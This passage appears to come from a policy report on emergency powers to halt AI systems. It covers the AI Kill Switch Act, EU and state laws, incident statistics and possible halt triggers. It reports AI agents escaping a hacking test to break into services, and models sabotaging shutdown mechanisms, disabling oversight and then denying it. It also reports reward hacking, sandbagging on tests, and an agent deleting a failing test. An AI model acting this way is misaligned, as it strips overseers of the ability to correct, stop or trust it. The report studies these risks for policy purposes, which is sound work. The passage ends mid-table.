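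The incident also shows a danger in halting AI too broadly. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model running on its own hardware. An order that stopped every hosted model could leave other victims without access to those models too, and many would have no substitute ready.

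Two days after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, Stan (2026) reported in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*. The bill would let the Homeland Security Secretary order shutdowns, but it has not become law.

### Halt powers in other laws

Some other governments do have laws that mention stopping AI. They differ in who can act and in what circumstances.

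| Place | Who can call for a stop | What the power covers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The European Commission | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a general-purpose AI model |
| South Korea | A government agency | "Emergency shutdown" of an intelligent information service, at the agency's request |
| Vietnam | The responsible authorities | Suspending or withdrawing an AI system after a serious incident |
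| China | The regulators of generative AI services | Suspending a service whose provider commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one |
| United States | The Commerce Department | Exports of controlled technology, which it stretched in June 2026 to cover access to a model |
| California and New York | Nobody, under their frontier AI laws | These laws require safety disclosures and incident reports |

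The EU's power to order a halt comes from Article 93 of its AI Act. The article applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include all the leading models. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 is better suited to a regulatory dispute than to an emergency. The Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before it acts, and the article sets no timetable for a rapid halt. The Act also exempts most research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it may not have covered OpenAI's prototype, which the company never meant to release.

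The state laws in the United States could give officials earlier warning of an incident, but they don't give officials the power to stop it. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

No AI-specific federal law or order gives anyone the power to halt a running system, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government but explicitly did not authorize a mandatory license for new models.

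The government might try to use its general emergency powers instead. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president restrict many dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury Department has already used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is an even weaker basis than the export rules, because the act does not allow controls on "informational materials", which arguably include an AI model's answers. An existing emergency order on information technology is also a poor fit, because it is meant to keep out risky products from foreign adversaries.

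These powers also depend on a foreign connection. If an American company's AI agents began damaging hospital computers in Ohio while working for American customers, an export order would bar foreigners from using the model, but the agents could keep running. In June an order of this kind cut off all users only because Anthropic could not tell which ones were foreign. If AI companies learn to check nationality, the Commerce Department will no longer be able to stop all use of a model this way.

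Agencies that license particular machines have clearer authority to halt them. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. In 2021 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless testing permit of Pony.ai, a self-driving car company. Neither agency could use those powers to halt a general-purpose model running in a data center.

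Perez, a law professor, surveyed 40 laws, policies and other documents on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI. None fully explains how to coordinate a halt, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart. The 40 documents include companies' own policies, so the count doesn't show what share of countries have such rules. The missing instructions matter more than the count: a grid operator's emergency plan specifies how much power each company cuts, and Perez found nothing comparable for AI.

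### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez also studied how past AI incidents ended, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents under fixed rules. Perez resolved their disagreements by a set procedure and excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part.

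In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nobody stopped the system while it was causing harm. That figure probably overstates the problem. The database collects things that went wrong, so it is less likely to include cases where a stop prevented harm. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete also did not count as a stop.

Private organizations decided on 76 of the 241 stops, as when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it produced racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 stops came from a technical cutoff built into the system, which is what most people imagine when they hear "kill switch".

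Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 cases, someone had a usable way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. In 506 of those it was legal or institutional, meaning that the technology existed but nobody had clear authority to use it or to make someone else use it. In 126 the technology itself was missing. The balance was very different for agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision:

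| Type of system | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |

The result depends heavily on one classification decision. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to remove them. But there is also no reliable technology for screening out such content in advance, so another researcher might have counted many of these cases as technical. The 506 legal gaps include 236 cases of harm from information, a category that contains many of the deepfakes. Counting all 236 as technical would lower the legal share from 80% to 43%.

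The classifications are also uncertain. In about 80% of incidents, the two AI models agreed on how the system was stopped, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Corrected for chance, their agreement on feasibility was 0.32, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the classifications of five.

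The result for agentic systems, 30 technical gaps out of 35, is weak evidence that new legal powers would do little to stop AI agents, because 23 of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. A car that fails to detect a truck needs better sensors, which has little bearing on whether a developer could shut off an agent running in its own data center. The data also end in May 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion.

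Perez's figures also cover 120 incidents involving agentic systems. Somebody stopped the system in 38 of them, and in another 35 something needed to stop it was missing. The table does not show the other 47, but in those someone must have been able to stop the system and did not. With agentic systems, people therefore failed to use an available stop more often than they lacked one.

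## What emergency halt powers have been proposed for AI?

People use the term "kill switch" to mean either a duty on AI companies to be able to switch off their own systems or a power for someone else to order them to do so. Lawmakers have long imposed the first kind of duty for dangerous machines, but it does not settle who else may order a machine to be stopped. Perez recounts that in 1893 Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed.

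Only some of the recent proposals to require AI kill switches would let officials order a shutdown, according to *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, which has received most of the attention, would both require kill switches and let officials order a shutdown. The guide also lists Senate bill S. 5417, a House bill from Representative Tom Kean Jr. and an order by California's governor.

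### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9917, has a sponsor from each party: Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. The two representatives introduced it on July 23, 2026, just after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. They had started work on it earlier. The copy on Lieu's website is dated July 13, although they may have changed the text before introducing it.

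In that version, the bill covers an AI system if the computing power that went into developing it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company must meet three further conditions. It operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, it offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Some hypothetical companies show where the line falls:

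| Company | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that earned $3 billion last year from models that each took $400 million of computing | Yes | It meets every condition |
| A new developer that put an equally expensive model on sale this year | Not before next year | It had no revenue last year |
| A software company that earned $700 million from an assistant built on another company's model | Probably | The bill includes products that incorporate a covered system |
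| A developer that publishes its model's weights and hosts no service | No | It does not sell access to the model |
| A cloud company that only rents out chips | Probably not | It supplies hardware, and its customers operate the models |

The sponsors presumably mean the revenue condition to apply to a company's covered systems taken together, but it is ambiguous. If it applies to each system separately, a new model could be exempt for its first calendar year because it had no revenue the year before. Under that reading, the law would not have covered Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic released it in June 2026.

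The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that. The department could therefore close some gaps without a new law.

### What companies must be able to do

The department would also have 90 days to issue rules requiring covered companies to maintain the ability to do four things:

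- stop a system's inference
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The bill does not define "shut down", and it never mentions stopping a training run.

While writing these rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated set of responses to a credible risk. A company might slow a model's answers, disable one capability, or move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. This is the closest the bill comes to a utility's load-shedding plan, which lists hospitals and other circuits that should keep power. But the Secretary only has to consider these measures and could leave them out of the rules.

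### When the Secretary could give an order

The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event count, provided they happen outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
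- a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Three of the four require no actual damage. The definition of loss of control is especially broad. It lists serious examples, such as a system gaining access to its own weights without authorization, but isn't limited to them. If a programmer tells an AI agent to fix a program that fails a test, and the agent deletes the test instead, then on a literal reading the agent has pursued a goal that nobody intended, and the Secretary could act.

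The Secretary's power to order action would be narrower, because the action must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The action may include any of the four that companies must be able to carry out.

However, the Secretary could act only after an incident. Some incidents would allow action before anyone was harmed, such as a system hiding its actions, but a credible warning that a system was about to do something terrible would not be enough. ERCOT, by contrast, ordered its first power cut in 2021 because its reserves had run low, before the grid's frequency was in serious danger.

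### Evidence, penalties and appeals

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of what the system did). It must also tell operators and users how the order affects them, as far as it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. It must do all this "as soon as practicable". The department must then verify compliance itself, for instance by audit or inspection, and the Secretary must report the incident and the order to Congress. Perez found that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover preserving evidence, so the preservation requirement would be a meaningful addition.

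A company that defies an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, almost 13 times the 2026 maximum for breaking a grid reliability standard. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. The higher penalty would be ruinous for the smallest covered company, with revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. For a company a hundred times larger, it would be about 15% of daily revenue, which management might choose to pay during a short dispute. The department can impose a penalty only after notice and a hearing, but it can also refer a case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

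A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and must keep obeying it in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to reply, and if there is no reply, the request is denied. The company also has 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. If this procedure had applied to the Fable order of June 12, Anthropic would have had an answer by June 19 at the latest. Fable came back on July 1, after negotiations with no set timetable.

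### Would it have applied in June and July 2026?

The bill probably would not have authorized the order against Fable, even if one argues that a model tricked into helping an attacker is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing, and the evidence against Fable came from Amazon's researchers, who were testing its safeguards. The bill also would not stop the Commerce Department from using export law in the same way again.

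The Hugging Face intrusion is a closer case. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to two obstacles: the breach began inside a test, and it involved a model that OpenAI had not released. But the bill defines red-teaming, which is testing that deliberately looks for a system's flaws, as taking place in a "controlled environment", and the agents had left theirs. Some of them also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not the unreleased prototype. The bill would be clearer if it said that the red-teaming exemption ends when a system escapes from its test.

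Even if the bill had applied, it would have done little to speed up the response. A company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role on July 20, so its report would have been due by August 4, more than three weeks after the attack peaked. The Secretary could act on information from other sources, but Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI found out only the day before it told the public. A grid company is expected to tell its coordinator as soon as it realizes it cannot carry out an instruction.

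### What the bill leaves out

The bill gives the Secretary no power over companies merely because they provide compute. A cloud company that sells access to a covered model might qualify as an operator, but one that only rents out machines would not. If a developer ignored an order or had lost control of its own servers, the Secretary could not tell the data center to disconnect them.

The Energy Secretary's orders in a grid security emergency expire after 15 days unless the President issues a new finding, but an AI shutdown order would stay in force until the Secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside.

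The bill also sets no conditions, such as repairs or tests, that would entitle a company to resume service, though the company can ask for reconsideration. An order under the bill would probably lead to a bargain like the one that brought Fable back, with the company's product offline during negotiations.

Each order also goes to "the covered entity at issue", so the Secretary would need a separate basis for acting against each company. A reliability coordinator can instruct every company in its area, including those that didn't cause the problem. A coordinator must also act when it sees a threat, whereas the Secretary only "may" act.

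The lack of preparation could matter more than any of these legal gaps. Feldgoise and colleagues list what someone would need to know before issuing an order: where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. The bill's audits address how to check that the measure worked, and its requirement of a proportionate response partly addresses disruption. The bill does not require a contact list, a tested communication channel or a drill, all of which grid operators rely on.

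### The arguments over the bill

Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI and a supporter of the bill, said in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, also supports the bill and compared it to keeping a foot ready at the brake. Moran, who expects AI to keep advancing and thinks it should, presented the bill as a way for humans to keep control of what they build.

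Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) relies on the Hugging Face intrusion, in which AI agents used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services. It argues that a human who did that would have committed a felony. The comparison shows that the conduct was serious, but a kill switch would not have revealed whose agents they were.

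The Fable order provides a better argument for legislation. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's view that the US government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for deciding when or by what standard to use it. If the government will shut models down anyway, a law with named triggers, a report to Congress and a route to court is better than a letter citing export rules. This argument would be stronger if the bill made its procedure the only one allowed.

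Critics worry about the consequences of using the switch. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that companies that have built services on a model would lose them when it went offline. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes much further, as its title suggests. It opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out its human controllers, and calls such scenarios science fiction. The scenario still exposes a weakness in the bill, because a developer locked out of its servers could not use a switch that runs on them. Somebody at the data center would have to disconnect the machines.

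Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when. That criticism is only partly fair to this bill, which names the official and lists the actions. The bill is less clear about when the official could act, because so much could count as a loss of control.

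Perez uses an escalator's stop button to show that an off switch can fail in two opposite ways. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. He died ten days later. But anyone can press the button for no reason, and the sudden stop can injure people. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act mostly fear that a switch won't be used when it is needed, while critics mostly fear that it will be used when it isn't, and a law that only requires an off switch does little to prevent either failure.

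The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the year. House Democrats, who will control the House from January, have since elected him caucus chair. A rival bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, deals with oversight of frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast reports that, as introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, later circulated a summary of a version that would keep state laws with stronger protections. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevented states from going beyond federal standards.

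### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed SB 1047 two years before Lieu's bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which included stopping training, and to describe in advance the conditions under which they would do it. It would have gone further than the AI Kill Switch Act by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. But it gave no official a standing power to order a halt in an emergency.

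Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, objecting that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The same day, he announced that he had signed a narrower law requiring the state's emergency services office to do more to assess the threats that generative AI posed to critical infrastructure (Governor of California, 2024).

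On September 18, 2026, after the summer's incidents, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order directs the state's Government Operations Agency to speed up work under recent AI oversight laws, according to MyNewsLA's *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026). CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order asks experts to consider a shutoff and independent audits, but does not require a shutoff.

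Newsom named four experts on September 23: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists two of the ideas before them: placing independent reviewers inside frontier developers to check their safety work, and requiring the companies to develop an emergency shutoff.

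Both ideas concern what companies must have in place, and neither specifies who could order them to use the shutoff. California's November 18 recommendations could lead to legislation, but they don't bind companies on their own. In an emergency, the reviewers might be more useful than the shutoff. An independent reviewer inside OpenAI in July might have linked the intrusion to the company's agents sooner, given access to its monitoring data.

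### Blocking training, or ordering the data center

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has focused on an earlier stage. In September 2026 he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checkpoints as models become more capable. Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan the same day. In November Amodei called for the government to have the power to block risky training.

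Blocking a training run costs the developer time and computing, but it is less disruptive than halting a finished model because hospitals, banks and other customers don't depend on the model yet. Officials would usually also have longer to decide, since large runs last for weeks or months. But this power is more like a building permit than an order to shed load, because it does nothing about a model already in use or about copies that someone has stolen or published. Perez makes the same objection to the September plan, which addresses how quickly companies develop AI but not how anyone would stop a system that is already running.

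Perez's own proposal is aimed at running systems. It has three parts that are meant to make a stop possible:

1. Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent at each place where someone could halt it. For the agent described earlier, whose model runs in a developer's data center and whose software runs on a customer's machines, that means at least two places.
2. In an emergency, a public authority could order infrastructure companies to interrupt a system. These orders would be short and would have to give reasons.
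3. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to see the evidence on which a decision to stop must rest.

Further safeguards would apply when a stop fails. They include fallbacks that do not depend on AI, so that an essential service could continue.

The second part would fill the largest gap in the AI Kill Switch Act. It could work when a developer refused to act or was unable to, and when an open-weight model was running on rented machines. It also resembles the grid more closely, since a load-shedding order binds the company that can open the switch, regardless of who caused the problem. However, a compute provider may know very little about what its customers are running, and disconnecting the wrong machines would stop someone else's work.

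*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes the broadest power, which would let governments "pull the plug" on several companies at once, and raises the possibility of an international switch. It also describes a developer that notices a serious problem in a rival's system and spends hours or days trying to reach the right person. A common authority would give the developer somebody to call, but a warning helps only if the person who answers understands it, as AEP found when it called FirstEnergy in 2003.

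### Would a NERC for AI give orders?

Other proposals would create a new body to oversee AI companies. Google has proposed an industry-funded regulator, citing NERC as a precedent. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. Covino had earlier argued for following the NERC model.

NERC is a precedent for writing and enforcing rules. Reliability coordinators, not NERC, ordered the cuts in Texas in 2021 and New Orleans in 2025, and a NERC standard obliged companies to obey. An AI body that copied only NERC could require off switches, set reporting deadlines and run drills, but nobody would be in charge in an emergency. To copy the whole arrangement, it would also need a standard like IRO-001 and a control room staffed day and night. The kind of standards body Hassabis has in mind would also have to decide whether to give emergency orders as well as write rules.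 Google's regulator could in principle do both, but its precedent supports only writing and enforcing rules.

Another American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for securities brokers under a federal agency's supervision. FINRA also has a limited halt power, since it can make its members stop trading certain securities sold outside the stock exchanges. One organization can therefore both write rules and order a halt, although halting trades in one security is much simpler than halting an AI model that thousands of businesses use.

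The main argument for an industry body is expertise. The people who know how to shut down large AI services safely mostly work for the companies that run them, as grid operators work for power companies. With industry funding, the body also wouldn't depend on Congress for its budget.

The grid's history gives two reasons for caution. An AI regulator that companies set up voluntarily would resemble NERC's predecessor, which could not punish anyone. NERC's standards also take a long time to write, whereas Anthropic released, withdrew and re-released Fable within about three weeks. A slow process could still produce a lasting rule about who must obey whom, but it would work poorly for deciding which models are currently dangerous.

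### The proposals beside a grid coordinator

| | Grid reliability coordinator | AI Kill Switch Act | Perez's emergency orders | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Control-room staff of a regional body | Homeland Security Secretary | A public authority | The developer itself |
| Trigger | A threat to the area's reliability | A covered incident that has already occurred | An emergency, with reasons given | Conditions the developer sets out in advance |
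| Speed | Minutes, using plans made beforehand | No fixed deadline; two other officials consulted first | Intended for emergencies | Prompt shutdown once the developer decides |
| Scope | All the relevant power companies in the area | The covered company at issue | Infrastructure companies | Models the developer controls, including those in training |
| Review | Afterward, by enforcement bodies and FERC | Reconsideration within a week; appeals court | The stated reasons give reviewers something to test | None needed for the developer's own decision |
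| Restart | The coordinator tells companies when to reconnect | No conditions | Orders are short | The developer decides |

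## What should trigger an AI halt, and what harm would the halt do?

Under every proposed halt power, someone must decide that an emergency has begun. Grid operators can judge this partly from frequency, a single number that every control room on an interconnection can read. Engineers know roughly which frequencies are dangerous because they know what generators can tolerate. Some orders to shed load depend on less direct evidence. In New Orleans in 2025, MISO ordered load shed because of a computer model's forecast of what the next failure would do, but the forecast concerned particular lines with known limits.

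AI companies also measure things like how many requests their models answer and how heavily their chips are used, but nobody knows of a value for any of these at which a model becomes dangerous. The closest thing to such a threshold is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That figure helps determine which companies the law covers, but it can't be used to detect an emergency because a model that has passed it stays above it permanently.

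### Five possible triggers

Without a single number to watch, a halt power would have to rely on events or findings.

| Possible trigger | Who sees it first | Rough speed | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into a computer system | Usually the victim | Hours or days, and longer to learn whose agent it was | Mostly, from the victim's records |
| A developer loses control of a running model | The developer, if its monitoring works | Seconds to weeks | Only with access to the developer's records |
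| A model reaches a dangerous level of capability | The developer's testers | Days or weeks of testing | Partly, if they can run their own tests |
| AI suddenly does much more of a developer's research | The developer | Weeks or months | Hardly at all |
| Someone finds a way to misuse a model | A researcher, a customer or an attacker | Minutes to repeat, days to assess | Yes, if the finder shares the method |

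A confirmed intrusion is the halt trigger with the best evidence, because the victim has its own records and no reason to protect the developer. But by the time an intrusion is confirmed, the harm has started, and the victim may not know whose model to stop. Hugging Face announced an intrusion into its systems four days before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents.

Loss of control could in principle produce a much faster signal. AI agents often go wrong gradually, through steps that each look sensible. The closest thing AI has to a grid relay is a monitor like the one in a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori, which Perez describes. That simple monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

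Unlike a power grid, which cannot hide its frequency, an AI model can work against its monitor. Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In other experiments that Perez reviews, models secretly disabled their oversight and then denied it. Perez cautions that these artificial situations show what is possible, not what is common. In a benchmark of more realistic tasks, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%. If more capable models get better at avoiding detection, a drop in alarms could mean either that the models have become safer or that the monitors have stopped working.

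A related problem with capability thresholds is that a model can deliberately do badly on a test. Test results can also be ambiguous without any deception. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model into isolated test environments, but it continued developing the model. That may have been a sensible response to an uncertain result, but it also shows how much room a threshold leaves for judgment, even when the developer wrote it.

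A jump in automated research worries people because AI could then improve faster than anyone can check it. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing the jump. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, but only every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Perez reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed two interruptions to its own development, about six and four months after they happened. In February it had undone some of the training of a model called Mythos Preview after finding reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task properly. In April it had frozen some of its training environments.

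A misuse finding is easier to check because others can repeat it, but they may still disagree about how much it matters, as Anthropic and the government did over Fable. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same one. That rule is reasonable for judging a developer's conduct, but the rival's model matters a lot when deciding on a halt, because stopping one model does little good if attackers can switch to another.

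Outsiders can verify intrusions and misuse findings, so these could justify quick, narrow halt orders. Capability thresholds and automated research are better handled through slower decisions about training, security and release. A central halt power would be most valuable after a loss of control, but outsiders would then have the least evidence of their own.

### Seconds on the grid, days in AI law

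Most grid control rooms get new readings every two to six seconds. Officials who oversee AI get written reports, and the law gives companies days to send most of them.

| Rule | Normal deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days from discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
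| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days if the incident may have caused a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice, for general-purpose models | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The law firm article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts the two states' normal deadlines. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* covers the rules for high-risk systems, a legal category based mainly on a system's purpose. Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily use the code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the code's deadlines. Companies that sign the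 code must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving an incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

Comparing these deadlines with grid readings is a little unfair, because the AI rules, like the reports power companies write after a disturbance, are meant to help officials learn from what happened. But a grid coordinator also has live readings, while an AI regulator may have only the reports.

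The countdown to a reporting deadline can also start late. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes language under which New York's 72 hours begin once a company has determined that an incident occurred. Lawmakers have since amended the law, but if the final version works the same way, a slow investigation would delay the report.

Some serious events may not count at all. California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

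- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, actually leads to harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

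The Hugging Face intrusion could probably qualify only under the last of these, since there were no reported injuries and no damage on that scale. But the law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI could argue that this exclusion applies because its agents were in a hacking test. A regulator could answer that the test was supposed to measure hacking, not to make agents escape and evade the software that scored them. So it is unclear whether California law would have required a report.

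The reports would be of limited use in an emergency. California's reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. New York's must ask for the same information, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. Neither form has to ask whether the model is still running or whom to call to stop it. Members of the public can also file reports, which could help when a victim notices an incident before the developer does. But Perez points out that neither state tells the receiving office what to do with a report, or ensures that the office has the expertise and authority to intervene.

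### Companies judging their own triggers

Perez uses the term "self-judging trigger" for a rule under which a company decides whether its own system has become dangerous enough to stop. For example, developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise to restrict or withdraw a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. Of the 40 laws, policies and other documents Perez surveyed, only South Korea's and Vietnam's contain a risk-based trigger that doesn't depend on the company's judgment. South Korea's is imminent harm to someone's life or body. Vietnam's applies if the state decides that a system already in use when its law took effect could cause serious harm.

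A company has reasons to delay shutting down its own AI system. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, who thinks companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch even where one is trivial to build. A shutdown costs the company money and helps its competitors, and it may prove unnecessary if the danger turns out to be minor.

Companies sometimes stop anyway. Anthropic interrupted its own training twice in early 2026, and OpenAI restricted its work on Astra. These cases are encouraging, but none cut off a paying customer, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if a halt meant taking its main product offline.

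Other industries also depend on companies for safety information, but they have better ways of checking it. An airline does not build its own aircraft, but it employs engineers who understand them and records data from every flight. It also has to report certain problems, and an independent investigator examines accidents. By contrast, a bank or hospital that uses an AI model can't inspect it. Either may be the first to notice a problem, but has to rely on the developer to explain it.

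Giving the decision to the government would not solve this on its own. Officials ordered Fable restricted on evidence that an outside security expert found unconvincing. Officials need their own access to the facts, as AEP had in 2003 when it used equipment at its end of a power line to confirm a failure that FirstEnergy could not see.

Perez proposes several ways to get officials better evidence. EU law currently requires a business that uses a high-risk system to report a serious incident first to the provider and then to regulators. Perez would require it to tell both at once. Regulators who received credible evidence from such a business would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Outside evaluators would also have a legal right to inspect models and challenge a developer's findings.

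These changes would help with problems that develop over days or weeks, but they would be too slow for an agent that does its damage in ten minutes. To stop such an agent, companies and regulators would have to agree beforehand on which monitor readings should trigger an automatic halt, much as grid engineers choose relay settings long before a blackout. Regulators could then test the monitor before an emergency instead of arguing about its readings during one.

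### When is a halt worth its cost?

A simple rule is to halt a system when

p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the emergency is real, H is the harm a halt would prevent if it is real, and C is the harm the halt itself would do. H excludes harm that would happen anyway, for instance because an agent has already sent a damaging email or copies of the model are running elsewhere.

Suppose that stopping a model for a day costs $100 million and would prevent $2 billion of harm in a real emergency. Halting is worthwhile if the probability of a real emergency is above 100 / 2,000, or 5%, so an official who waited to be 90% sure would act far too late.

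The next problem is estimating p when an alarm goes off. Suppose that one day in 1,000 brings a true emergency. The alarm catches 95% of these and misfires on 1% of other days. Over 100,000 days, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No emergency | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real. The alarm is fairly accurate, but ordinary days are so common that even a 1% error rate produces many more false alarms than real ones. There would be a real emergency about every three years and a false alarm about every 100 days.

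With these numbers, an official who has to choose immediately between stopping the model and doing nothing should stop it, because 9% is more than 5%. But those are rarely the only choices. Suppose the official could also cut off just the suspicious accounts, which costs $5 million and prevents 60% of the harm. Or the official could spend an hour checking whether the alarm is real, during which 10% of the harm would occur. If the check always gives the right answer, the average benefit per alarm, after subtracting the cost of acting, is:

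| Response to the alarm | Average net benefit |
|---|---|
| Stop the model at once | $74 million |
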